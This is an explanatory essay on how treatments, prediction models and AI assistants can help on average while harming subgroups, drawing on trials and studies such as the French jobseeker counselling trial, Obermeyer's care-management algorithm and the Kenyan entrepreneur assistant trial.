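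Using CVaR analysis, Kallus found with 90 percent confidence that the average effect would be negative in a group containing 56 percent of all jobseekers. This does not mean that 56 percent would be worse off, because most people in that group would probably be unemployed after six months with either kind of counselling, and the switch can harm only people who would have found work without it. When he used only four characteristics (age, dropping out of high school, African national origin and living in the Paris region), he found no significant harm.

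The method avoids some false alarms by predicting whether each participant loses with a model fitted without that participant's data. A model that picks the wrong profiles includes people who gain or misses people who lose, so with enough data it tends to understate the provable harm. Most of the searches for harmed patients in the Look AHEAD trial lacked this safeguard.

The evidence has other weaknesses. Jobseekers may compete for the same vacancies, which the method does not account for. Whether someone finds any work within six months is also a poor indicator of their pay or how long the job lasts.

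Whether the FNA should affect the decision depends on how a government weighs losses against gains. Suppose it considers costing someone a job λ times as bad as finding someone a job is good. Because the share helped is ATE + FNA, the value of the switch is

(ATE + FNA) − λ · FNA = ATE − (λ − 1) · FNA

If λ is 1, the decision depends only on the average, not on the FNA. If λ is 2, the government should reject the switch if it harms more than 1.22 percent of jobseekers. The trial can show whether it does only if the lower bound on the FNA is above 1.22 percent or the upper bound is below it.

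### The case for giving extra weight to harm

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, and Scott Mueller argue that doctors should consider how many patients a treatment would harm, as well as its average effect. Ideally, they would treat only patients who recover because of the treatment, because treating people who would recover anyway is wasteful and treating people who would recover only without it is harmful. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson, is on the same side of the debate. Such approaches can express the medical principle "first, do no harm" by counting a death that a treatment causes as worse than one it fails to prevent.

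*Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (Dawid and Senn, 2023) discusses an example from Mueller and Pearl that shows the appeal of this view. In an imaginary trial, a drug works equally well for women and men. Researchers also have records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered in the trial with the drug | 49% | 49% |
| Recovered in the trial without the drug | 21% | 21% |
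| Chose the drug and recovered | 19% | 49% |
| Chose the drug and did not recover | 51% | 21% |
| Declined the drug and recovered | 21% | 21% |
| Declined the drug and did not recover | 9% | 9% |

Judging from the trial alone, the drug could harm between 0 and 21 percent of either sex. Adding the records of patients' choices gives an exact figure for each. In the trial, 49 percent of men recovered with the drug. In the records, men who chose the drug and recovered also make up 49 percent of all men, so men who would decline it never recover if they take it. Most of these men recover without it, and those who do make up 21 percent of all men. The drug therefore harms 21 percent of men. The same reasoning shows that it harms no women. Two groups with identical trial results can thus differ greatly in how many people a treatment harms.

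### The case for maximizing recoveries

The statisticians Dawid and Senn reply that this information is useless or worse if the doctor does not know which men would decline the drug. The drug helps 49 percent of men and harms 21 percent. A doctor who gives harm three times the weight of benefit would withhold it from all men, because 3 × 21 is more than 49. Only 21 percent would then recover, instead of 49 percent. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how that could be ethical. A man who did not know how the drug would affect him would presumably agree and take it.

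They also doubt that anyone could safely combine the two kinds of data, because people in trials often differ from other patients. Patients can differ even between two parts of one trial. The TARGET trial compared the arthritis drug lumiracoxib with naproxen at some centres and with ibuprofen at others, under nearly identical rules. The two groups of patients differed at the start, and outcomes differed between the groups even among patients taking lumiracoxib.

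Their most basic objection is that there may be no fact about what would have happened to a patient under the other treatment. If recovery depends partly on chance, knowing everything about the patient might still give only a probability of recovery. In the 2023 interview *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid*, Dawid calls Pearl's use of counterfactuals in personalized medicine "utterly meaningless".

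Suppose an old and a new counselling programme each give every jobseeker a 50 percent chance of finding work, decided by something like a coin toss. If the two tosses are independent, a quarter of jobseekers would find work under the old programme but not under the new one, so the fraction negatively affected (FNA) is 25 percent. Yet every jobseeker has the same chance under both programmes, so it would be odd to reject the new one for harming a quarter of them.

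*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise between Pearl's and Dawid's views that keeps counterfactuals without assuming the world is deterministic. This may make the FNA meaningful, but it does not show that a loss caused by chance alone should count against a programme.

### Asking patients what they would choose

The men in the example would do best if doctors asked them whether they wanted the drug and gave it only to those who did. Then 70 percent of the men would recover, more than if doctors treated all of them or none. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, point out that ordinary averages are enough to discover this. The drug raises recovery by 70 percentage points among men who want it and lowers it by 70 points among those who do not. The harm seemed invisible only because the analysis of averages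 had left out the patients' preferences.

They prove a more general result about studies that properly combine a trial with records of patients' own choices. Researchers can prove from such data that a treatment harms some individuals if and only if they can prove that its average effect is negative among patients who want it or among those who do not. The French results fit this pattern, since Kallus could prove individual harm only because some profiles had a negative average effect.

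This result answers the claim that only a counterfactual analysis can detect harm, but it does not settle how much weight harm should get. Sarvet and Stensrud say in an earlier article, *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), that they promote neither approach, although most of their points count against giving harm extra weight. If the outcome is death, a policy that gives harm extra weight will generally let more people die, and nobody can check afterwards whether it spared the right people. The data also usually give only a range for the harm, so the decision may depend on whether an analyst plans for the worst case, minimizes the largest possible regret or assumes some likely value.

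Sarvet and Stensrud also question whether medicine works this way in practice. Doctors generally accept either of two treatments as proper care if their average results are equal, even though each may harm patients whom the other would have saved. Supporters of the counterfactual view point to US malpractice law, where a claim depends on whether the patient would have been fine "but for" the doctor's actions. On one reading, a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to do well without the treatment and badly with it. Such a case would count as harm under both approaches.

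### Russian roulette and cash bail

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) raise another objection in *Russian roulette*. In their example, someone must choose one of two guns, spin the cylinder and fire at themselves. Each gun holds one bullet, but one has six chambers and the other has seven. Anyone would choose the seven-chamber gun, which kills one time in seven instead of one in six.

Now suppose that a decision rule gives 1 point for choosing the six-chamber gun when the other would have killed, and half a point for choosing the seven-chamber gun when the other would have killed. If the two spins are independent, the expected scores are

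six chambers: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

seven chambers: ½ × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42

The rule selects the more dangerous gun. Gelman and Mikhaeil would keep the unequal weights but apply them to each gun's chance of survival instead of to the outcome of a particular spin. The rule would then select the seven-chamber gun because it offers the better chance of survival.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) defends the original kind of rule by applying the same numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or set cash bail. About 83 percent of released defendants avoid another arrest before trial, compared with 86 percent of those given bail. If each defendant's outcomes under release and bail are independent, bail prevents an arrest for 14 percent of defendants and causes one for 12 percent. A judge who considers harm caused by the state twice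 as bad as harm it fails to prevent might reasonably choose release.

The example is less persuasive than it looks, because the judge can reach that decision without counterfactuals. Bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or stay in jail, whatever happens later. An ordinary calculation that subtracts a fixed amount for this burden could also favour release, and Koch and colleagues mention this kind of calculation.

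Koch and colleagues have a better answer to the charge that counterfactual rules are incoherent. Sawant and Stensrud's tuberculosis example had shown that choosing between pairs of treatments by counting who does better can produce a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Koch and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can avoid this by ranking complete descriptions of what happens and what would have happened under every alternative. Each option then gets a single expected score, which rules out such cycles. However, the score can depend on which alternatives are available, so adding a third treatment may change how the first two compare.

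Koch and colleagues also argue that people care about what might have been. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 percent chance of $4,000 to a 25 percent chance of $3,000. No utility based only on the money received can explain both choices, but one that includes regret can. This is good evidence about how people choose, but a health service or employment agency may have good reasons to choose differently.

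Measurement remains the largest problem. Koch and Imai showed in earlier work that data can determine the expected score of a counterfactual rule in every situation only if the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each potential outcome. With two options, any such rule ranks policies exactly as some ordinary utility would, so a counterfactual rule for choosing between two programmes either matches an ordinary one or has an expected score that data generally cannot determine. With three or more options, some rules whose expected scores data can determine do rank policies differently from ordinary ones.

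This makes the FNA a poor basis for choosing between two programmes, but it can still serve as a warning. Kallus suggests then examining who is in the group that loses on average, which could help in designing a better programme. The French government could keep private counselling for the jobseekers who seem to do better with it and offer public counselling to the rest.

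## Clinical prediction models that fail some patient groups

The French trial compared two programmes directly. Hospitals more often use models that only predict what will happen to a patient, and doctors then decide what to do. Such a model can look accurate overall and still fail a group of patients. The three models in this section fail for different reasons, and a check that exposes one fault can miss the others.

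### A sleep-apnoea model that got worse for older women

In obstructive sleep apnoea, the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. Suriyakumar and colleagues trained two logistic regression models to screen for it, using data on 1,152 patients. The personalized model included age and sex, and the generic model did not. Personalization cut the overall training error from 20.4 to 19.4 percent but raised the error in two of six groups.

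| Group | Patients | Error, generic model | Error, personalized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |

These differences involve very few patients. If the error rates applied to all 1,152 patients, the personalized model would make about ten fewer mistakes in total, but about three more among women over 60 and one or two more among men under 30.

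As in the earlier example with 101 people, the cause is that the groups share coefficients. Logistic regression adds up a patient's risk factors on the scale of log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of disease. The personalized model has one coefficient for sex and one for each age band, so it makes the same adjustment for being female at 25 as at 70.

An invented example with the real group sizes shows which patients this harms. Suppose that, among patients with the same symptoms, being a woman under 60 lowers the log odds of apnoea by 1, and age and sex otherwise make no difference. The table shows the adjustments that fit the data best overall, using least squares as a simple stand-in for logistic regression.

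| Group | Patients | Correct adjustment | Generic model | Model with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men under 60 | 496 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| Women under 60 | 352 | −1 | −0.31 | −0.85 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 0 | −0.31 | +0.30 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 0 | −0.31 | −0.44 |

Adding age and sex brings the model's predictions much closer to the true probabilities for patients under 60, who make up almost three-quarters of the total. For women over 60, it moves the predictions further away, and this group, the smallest, again has the largest error. If a woman in this group has a 60 percent true probability of apnoea, the generic model predicts 52 percent and the personalized model 49 percent. With a cut-off of 50 percent, she would be referred for a sleep test only under the generic model.

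The model also uses the same symptom coefficients for every group. If a symptom is a strong sign of apnoea in most patients but a weak one in older women, the model will give it too much weight for them. Adding a separate term for each combination of age and sex would fix the example in the table, but fixing this problem requires separate symptom coefficients, or a separate model, for each group.

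### Could overall accuracy have revealed the fault?

The overall training error improved, so a developer could not have detected the problem from it. Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested the models on a fifth of the data, which they had kept out of training. On these new patients, the personalized model's overall error was 34.2 percent, one percentage point higher than the generic model's. No group's error fell, and in the worst-affected group it rose by 9.6 points. A developer who checked only the overall test error would have had reason to reject the model, but would not have known which patients it harmed.

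In another dataset, of intensive care patients, adding age and HIV status to the model left the overall test error unchanged at 18.9 percent, but one group's error fell by 16.4 percentage points and another's rose by 12.2. These changes could be seen only by comparing errors within each group.

Such comparisons are unreliable when groups are small. A fifth of the apnoea data is about 230 patients, of whom perhaps ten would be men under 30. One extra mistake among them would raise their error rate by 10 percentage points.

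### Two conditions for the fair use of personal data

The audit that Suriyakumar and colleagues propose makes these comparisons systematically. Write R_g(h) for the error rate of model h in group g, h₀ for the generic model, and h_g for the predictions that the personalized model gives to people who report that they belong to g. The use of personal data is fair if, for every group g and every other group g′,

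R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀)

R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′)

Suriyakumar and colleagues call the first condition rationality and the second envy-freeness. If both hold, people have no reason to withhold or falsify information. Developers need to train only one extra model, the generic one, but with six groups they have to make 6 comparisons for the first condition and 30 for the second.

Suriyakumar and colleagues audited models for six clinical datasets. They tested the usual design, a logistic regression with separate terms for each characteristic. When they measured error rates, they found a statistically significant violation for at least one group in four of the six datasets. They report such violations in five of the six when measuring the reliability of the predicted risks, and also in five when measuring the AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher risk than a random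 patient without it.

The exact counts may be unreliable. The tests used a 10 percent significance level. Unless the researchers corrected for multiple tests, testing six groups with no real differences would produce at least one false positive 47 percent of the time. The published table also lists six AUC violations for a model whose AUC improved in all six groups, which cannot be right. But the shared coefficients explain how personalization can help on average and still harm a group, so that finding does not depend on the counts.

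### Giving each group the best available model

No single design avoided violations in every dataset. In one dataset on heart patients, fitting a separate model to each group removed all violations. In another, replacing the separate terms for age and sex with a term for each combination fixed a violation for older men but created one for older women.

The remedy is to allow different models for different patient groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this on data from 2,066 critically ill patients on continuous dialysis, about half of whom died in intensive care. They compared a generic model with a personalized model that added sex and race, and with separate models trained on each group alone. The table shows each approach's reduction in test error relative to the generic model, in percentage points.

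| Group | Personalized model | Separate model |
|---|---|---|
| White women | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Black women | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| Women of other races | 6.6 | 9.1 |
| White men | 8.1 | 3.7 |
| Black men | −2.7 | 15.6 |
| Men of other races | −1.9 | 1.3 |

The personalized model cut the overall error by 1.4 points but made predictions worse for Black men and for men of other races. This last group would have had 5.6 points less error if they had reported any other race, so the model also violated the second condition. Using the generic model for both groups removes the harm relative to the generic model without changing anyone else's predictions. Using whichever of the three models works best for each group is better still. White men would keep the personalized model, and the other groups would do at least as well with the models chosen for them.

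The gains for small groups are probably exaggerated. The test set had only about 400 patients, so developers would need to check their choice of models on other patients. The largest gain may still be partly real, because the personalized model misclassified 55.5 percent of Black women, which is worse than random guessing.

### A care-management algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A fair-use audit takes the recorded outcome as the right one to predict, so it cannot detect a model with the wrong target. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found this fault in a commercial algorithm used across the United States. Health systems used its risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments.

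The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They could see the algorithm's inputs, target and scores, which is unusual for a commercial product, and link them to patients' later diagnoses, test results and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients above the 55th.

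At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race, but it predicted each patient's medical costs over the coming year, and Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

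Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly will then give a score of $8,000 to both a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending on Black patients, including trouble getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

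Overall accuracy could not have revealed this fault, because the algorithm predicted costs well. Checking its accuracy separately by race would not have helped either. Among patients with a median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they averaged $35,541 and $34,059. The audit that caught the fault compared something the algorithm was not trained to predict, patients' health, between Black and White patients with equal scores. In symbols, it checked whether

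E[Y | score, Black] = E[Y | score, White]

This is roughly true when Y is cost but false when Y is the number of chronic conditions.

### The effect of changing the target

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome. They then looked at the 3 percent of test patients with the highest scores.

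| Target | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The models differed much less in how well they found expensive or sick patients, so a developer comparing their overall performance might have accepted any of them.

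In the study's best-known result, a simulation raised the proportion of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Starting from the original algorithm's choices, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above that cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. A retrained model would probably produce a smaller increase, because it would have to predict illness, whereas the simulation could use the conditions that doctors had recorded.

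Doctors corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They kept the same training process and the same inputs, which excluded race.

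The number of illnesses a patient has is a better target than cost, but it doesn't measure how much the programme would help them. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients who would gain most requires estimates of the programme's effect, and that health systems instead assume the sickest patients gain most. Two people who each have five chronic conditions may benefit very differently from a nurse's help. The study therefore shows that the algorithm passed over sicker Black patients, but it does not measure how much their health suffered. Because places are limited, changing the target also takes places from some patients to give them to others. By contrast, a hospital can give one group a better apnoea model without making another group's predictions worse.

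### Accurate predictions that lead to harmful treatment decisions

A model can predict the right outcome accurately in every group and still do harm if its predictions lead doctors to treat the wrong patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to spare some of them the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients predicted to live longer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment, even though it helps them most because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

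Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survival before the model (everyone treated) | Survival after (only slow-growing treated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| All patients | 50% | 50% | 40% |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the model appears more accurate. If it predicts survival for patients with slow-growing tumours and death for those with fast-growing ones, it was right about 120 of the 200 patients before the policy (60 survivors and 60 deaths) and is right about 140 afterwards (60 and 80), so its accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent.

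The AUC rises too. For a model that makes only two different predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) show in the preprint of the paper. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors the model predicted would survive, and specificity is the share of deaths it predicted.

before: ½ × (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

after: ½ × (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

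Anyone judging the harmful policy by overall accuracy would therefore have thought it was working. They could have detected the harm from average survival, which fell from 50 to 40 percent. The prasugrel case was different because the average outcome improved while one group did worse.

Checking the model's calibration, by comparing predicted with actual risks, would also have detected a problem. The model predicted that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but only 20 percent did. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated on past patients loses its calibration once it changes patients' treatment in ways that affect their outcomes, as a useful model must.

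The hospital may take the gap as a sign that the model is out of date and retrain it on the new patients. The new model would predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, which is now correct, and the hospital would continue to withhold radiotherapy from them. The new data would not show that these patients could have done better with radiotherapy, because none of them received it.

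### When a fall in accuracy is good news

The AUC can also fall when a treatment policy helps patients. Suppose 100 people have a 40 percent risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10 percent risk, and nobody gets preventive treatment. A clinic starts treating the high-risk group and halves its risk to 20 percent. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60 because the two groups' risks are now closer together. A clinic that monitored only the AUC might abandon a policy that was working.

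Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how to interpret a change in the AUC when the earlier policy is known.

| New policy treats only | Earlier policy | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
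| Patients at high predicted risk | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

In each row, the new policy changes the treatment of only one of two groups. The AUC rises if the groups' outcomes move apart and falls if they move closer, so it shows whether the affected group did better or worse. This inference holds only if the model divides patients into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone alike, and the mix of patients stays the same. Few hospitals meet all three conditions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging models that hospitals have already put into use without a proper evaluation.

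### How likely is this in practice?

The evidence is theoretical. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without assuming extreme treatment effects. The problem can therefore occur without unusual conditions, but the simulations do not show how often it occurs in hospitals. The researchers note that doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment of patients with a poor outlook, but they do not show that these scores have harmed anyone.

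*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another hypothetical case, involving machines that add oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital might deny this treatment to anyone with a predicted survival below 10 percent, including some patients who have had a stem-cell transplant. Because the hospital would never try the treatment on these patients, it would not find out if the technology later improved enough to save them.

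Even a prediction that harms nobody can prevent doctors from learning from the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from predictions that change only how it comes about. For example, doctors may withdraw treatment because they predict that a patient will die. If the patient would have died even with treatment, the withdrawal does not change the outcome, but the doctors still cannot tell from the death whether their prediction was right.

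*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. The second idea needs caution because doctors may have treated those patients after seeing hopeful signs that the model missed, in which case the patients' better survival would not show that the treatment works for others.

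### Testing the decision as well as the prediction

The most direct test of how a model affects care is a cluster-randomized trial, in which randomly chosen doctors get access to the model and researchers compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model, because other things may have changed at the same time. They criticize US and European regulators for focusing on predictive performance in their plans for monitoring medical AI.

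Such a trial should also report results for each group, because the average could hide harm to some patients if others received better care.

The hospital could avoid the mistake by estimating how much radiotherapy helps each kind of patient instead of how long each is likely to live. This benefit, called the conditional average treatment effect, is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would keep overall survival at 50 percent, the same as treating everyone, and would spare the other half of the patients the side effects. The hospital cannot estimate the effect from its own records because it had always treated everyone. It would need data from a randomized trial, or records from elsewhere that are detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

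## AI assistants in randomized trials: who gained and who lost

Chat assistants give advice directly to the person who will act on it, and researchers can test their effects in randomized trials. In a trial with small businesses in Kenya, the average effect of an assistant was close to zero, but weaker businesses did worse with it and stronger ones probably did better.

### A business adviser for Kenyan entrepreneurs

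For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements. Their businesses included food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year, and the median business earned a profit of about $90 a month. The researchers randomly gave 322 owners a WhatsApp assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other 318 received business training guides from the International Labour Organization. Only one owner later mentioned the guides, so the trial in effect compared the assistant with no help.

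Owners reported their revenue and profits in four surveys over the next two months, and 97 percent completed all four. Otis and colleagues combined the answers into one index, measured in standard deviations, and capped extreme values so that a few very successful businesses could not dominate it. They then split the owners into two groups at the median of their pre-trial scores on the same index.

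| Owners | Effect of the assistant (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Gap between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The paper gives the lower limit of the last interval as −0.06, which must be a misprint because the P value is 0.013 and the interval should be centred on about 0.27.

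Otis and colleagues calculate that revenue or profit fell by about 8 percent in the weaker half of businesses and rose by about 15 percent in the stronger half. The loss is better established than the gain because the interval for the stronger half includes zero. The loss counts as subgroup harm because the weaker businesses did worse than similar businesses without the assistant.

The average effect is quite uncertain. Monthly profits in the control group averaged about 25,700 shillings during the trial, with a standard deviation of about 27,900, according to the online appendix that Otis and colleagues later published. By those figures, the interval for all owners runs from roughly a 7 percent fall in mean profit to a 17 percent rise.

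### A planned comparison with an unexpected result

The researchers registered their analysis plan in August 2023, before assigning owners to the two groups. They planned to compare effects by earlier performance, gender and how often owners already used ChatGPT. The effects clearly differed only by earlier performance. In the appendix, they correct for the three comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those called significant. This raises the smallest P value from about 0.01 to 0.03.

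This comparison was planned, so it is better evidence than most of the subgroup findings from Look AHEAD. But it meets only half of Peto's standard, which also requires investigators to predict the direction of the difference. Otis and colleagues call the harm unexpected, and earlier experiments had found that AI helped weaker workers most.

The strength of the result also depends on the scale. The results were weakest on a version of the index that the plan included, which used a roughly logarithmic scale to measure proportional changes. Otis and colleagues set that version aside because it gives enormous weight to businesses that report no revenue. Their objection is sound, but for an owner with very little income, a loss may matter more as a proportion of income than as an amount in shillings.

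A machine-learning analysis that divided owners into halves by predicted effect suggests that the effect varied more than the planned split shows. The average effect was −0.27 (−0.43 to −0.12) in the half with lower predicted effects and +0.35 (0.14 to 0.56) in the half with higher ones. Owners with stronger businesses were much more common in the higher half, but earlier performance did not fully determine which half an owner was in.

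The version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a somewhat smaller gap of just over 0.20 standard deviations. It puts the loss for weaker businesses at nearly 10 percent and says that stronger ones "may have benefited" by over 15 percent. An article by Columbia Business School omits "may have" and states that high performers reported gains of more than 15 percent. All these accounts describe the same 640 owners, and none is a replication.

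### Similar advice, different choices

Weaker and stronger owners used the assistant about equally often and asked about similar topics. The researchers trained a model to predict from an owner's questions whether the owner was in the weaker or stronger half. It was right 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group. It did no better when predicting from the assistant's answers.

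Weaker and stronger owners used the advice differently. About 53 percent of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising when they described changes to their business, compared with 41 percent of those without it. Stronger owners with the assistant described less common changes. One found another source of power for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

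Otis and colleagues conclude that weaker owners tended to pick generic advice that cut their prices or raised their costs without bringing in enough customers. Conversations between the assistant and a milk seller with a weaker business show how this could happen. The seller's supplier had raised its prices, and customers left when the seller did the same. The assistant suggested bulk discounts and occasional "buy one get one free" offers, which could easily turn a thin profit into a loss. The seller later tried cheese and yoghurt, but could not find a reliable supplier and got poor feedback from customers.

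However, the appendix shows that stronger owners without the assistant were the most likely to mention discounts and advertising, at 55 percent. The assistant therefore moved weaker owners toward what more successful owners were already doing. Discounts may still have been wrong for the weaker owners' businesses, but something else may have caused their losses.

The text analysis was exploratory. The researchers had also planned to test seven explanations, such as better management practices or use of time, but none showed a clear effect after correction for multiple tests. They first suggested that weaker owners lost out because they asked for help with harder tasks, but when they later compared the questions, they found no such difference.

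The researchers had warned owners that the assistant might give bad advice and told them to think carefully before following it, but this was evidently not enough. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might help owners use AI advice better, but the trial did not test this. Offering the assistant only to the stronger half would raise the average gain from about 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations, but it would also widen the gap between the two halves unless the weaker half got other help.

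### Faster service and worse ratings at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern among customer service agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. In a four-week trial in early 2024, the company randomly gave 2,895 of 5,940 agents an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestions. All the agents had worked there for less than a year.

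On average, agents with access identified the customer's problem 7.9 percent faster, and their ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days did not change. Ni and colleagues then divided the agents into fifths by their average rating in the four weeks before the trial.

| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating | Dissatisfied customers | Customers who came back |
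|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.4% | +0.81 | −21.5 points | No clear change |
| Second fifth | −10.4% | +0.19 | −5.1 points | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | −10.9% | +0.08 | −2.1 points | No clear change |
| Fourth fifth | −7.1% | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Highest fifth | −3.9% | −0.28 | +7.0 points | +0.9 points |

A manager who tracked only the time needed to identify problems would have seen an improvement in every group, but in the highest fifth, customers were less satisfied and slightly more likely to need help again.

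Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted how the best agents worked. Agents handle two or three chats at once, and the best ones may have turned to other customers while the first was still waiting. For this group, always using the assistant rather than never using it would lengthen customers' total wait for replies by an estimated 9 percent and raise the share who came back within ten minutes by 3.5 percentage points. These agents actually used it in about 18 percent of chats. The researchers found no sign that the best agents had harder cases, relied more on poor suggestions, took longer to decide or had more chats than similar agents without the assistant.

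The effects on ratings are probably exaggerated in both the highest and lowest fifths of agents. Some agents were in the highest fifth partly because they had a lucky month before the trial, so their ratings would tend to fall even without the assistant. Ratings in the lowest fifth would tend to rise for the same reason. Comparing agents who had the assistant with agents from the same fifth who did not would cancel out this regression to the mean. But the regression model that Ni and colleagues describe subtracts a daily trend shared by all agents, and they do not mention a separate trend for each fifth.

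The published numbers show signs of this problem. In the lowest fifth, the average rating of agents with the assistant rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98. The estimated effect was 0.81, so the calculation seems to have subtracted almost nothing for improvement that would have happened anyway. The effects on ratings in the five groups also average about 0.16 if the unclear one is counted as zero, which is four times the effect for all agents. By contrast, the effects on the time needed to identify problems average 7.7 percent, close to the 7.9 percent for all agents. This is expected because the researchers did not sort agents by speed.

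It is still plausible that the best agents did worse with the assistant. The increase in customers who came back is better evidence of this than the fall in ratings, although an agent with a lucky month for ratings may also have had unusually few returning customers. Alibaba gave the assistant to all agents the day after the trial ended.

The two trials also involved very different tasks. Alibaba's assistant helped with one problem at a time, and agents had to follow standard procedures. The Kenyan owners each received about two dozen suggestions, on anything from crop pests to loyalty schemes, and had to judge for themselves which would work. Otis and colleagues think this freedom explains why weaker users lost in their trial but gained in earlier ones. If they are right, developers cannot assume that an assistant will help weaker users with one task because it helped them with another.

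### A trial of personalization itself

Both trials compared having an assistant with not having one. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared three versions of a chatbot to isolate the effect of personalization. The 992 participants talked to the chatbot about their personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version received summaries of the participant's earlier conversations, another received a summary of their answers to a questionnaire about their life and personality, and the third had no personal information from outside the current conversation.

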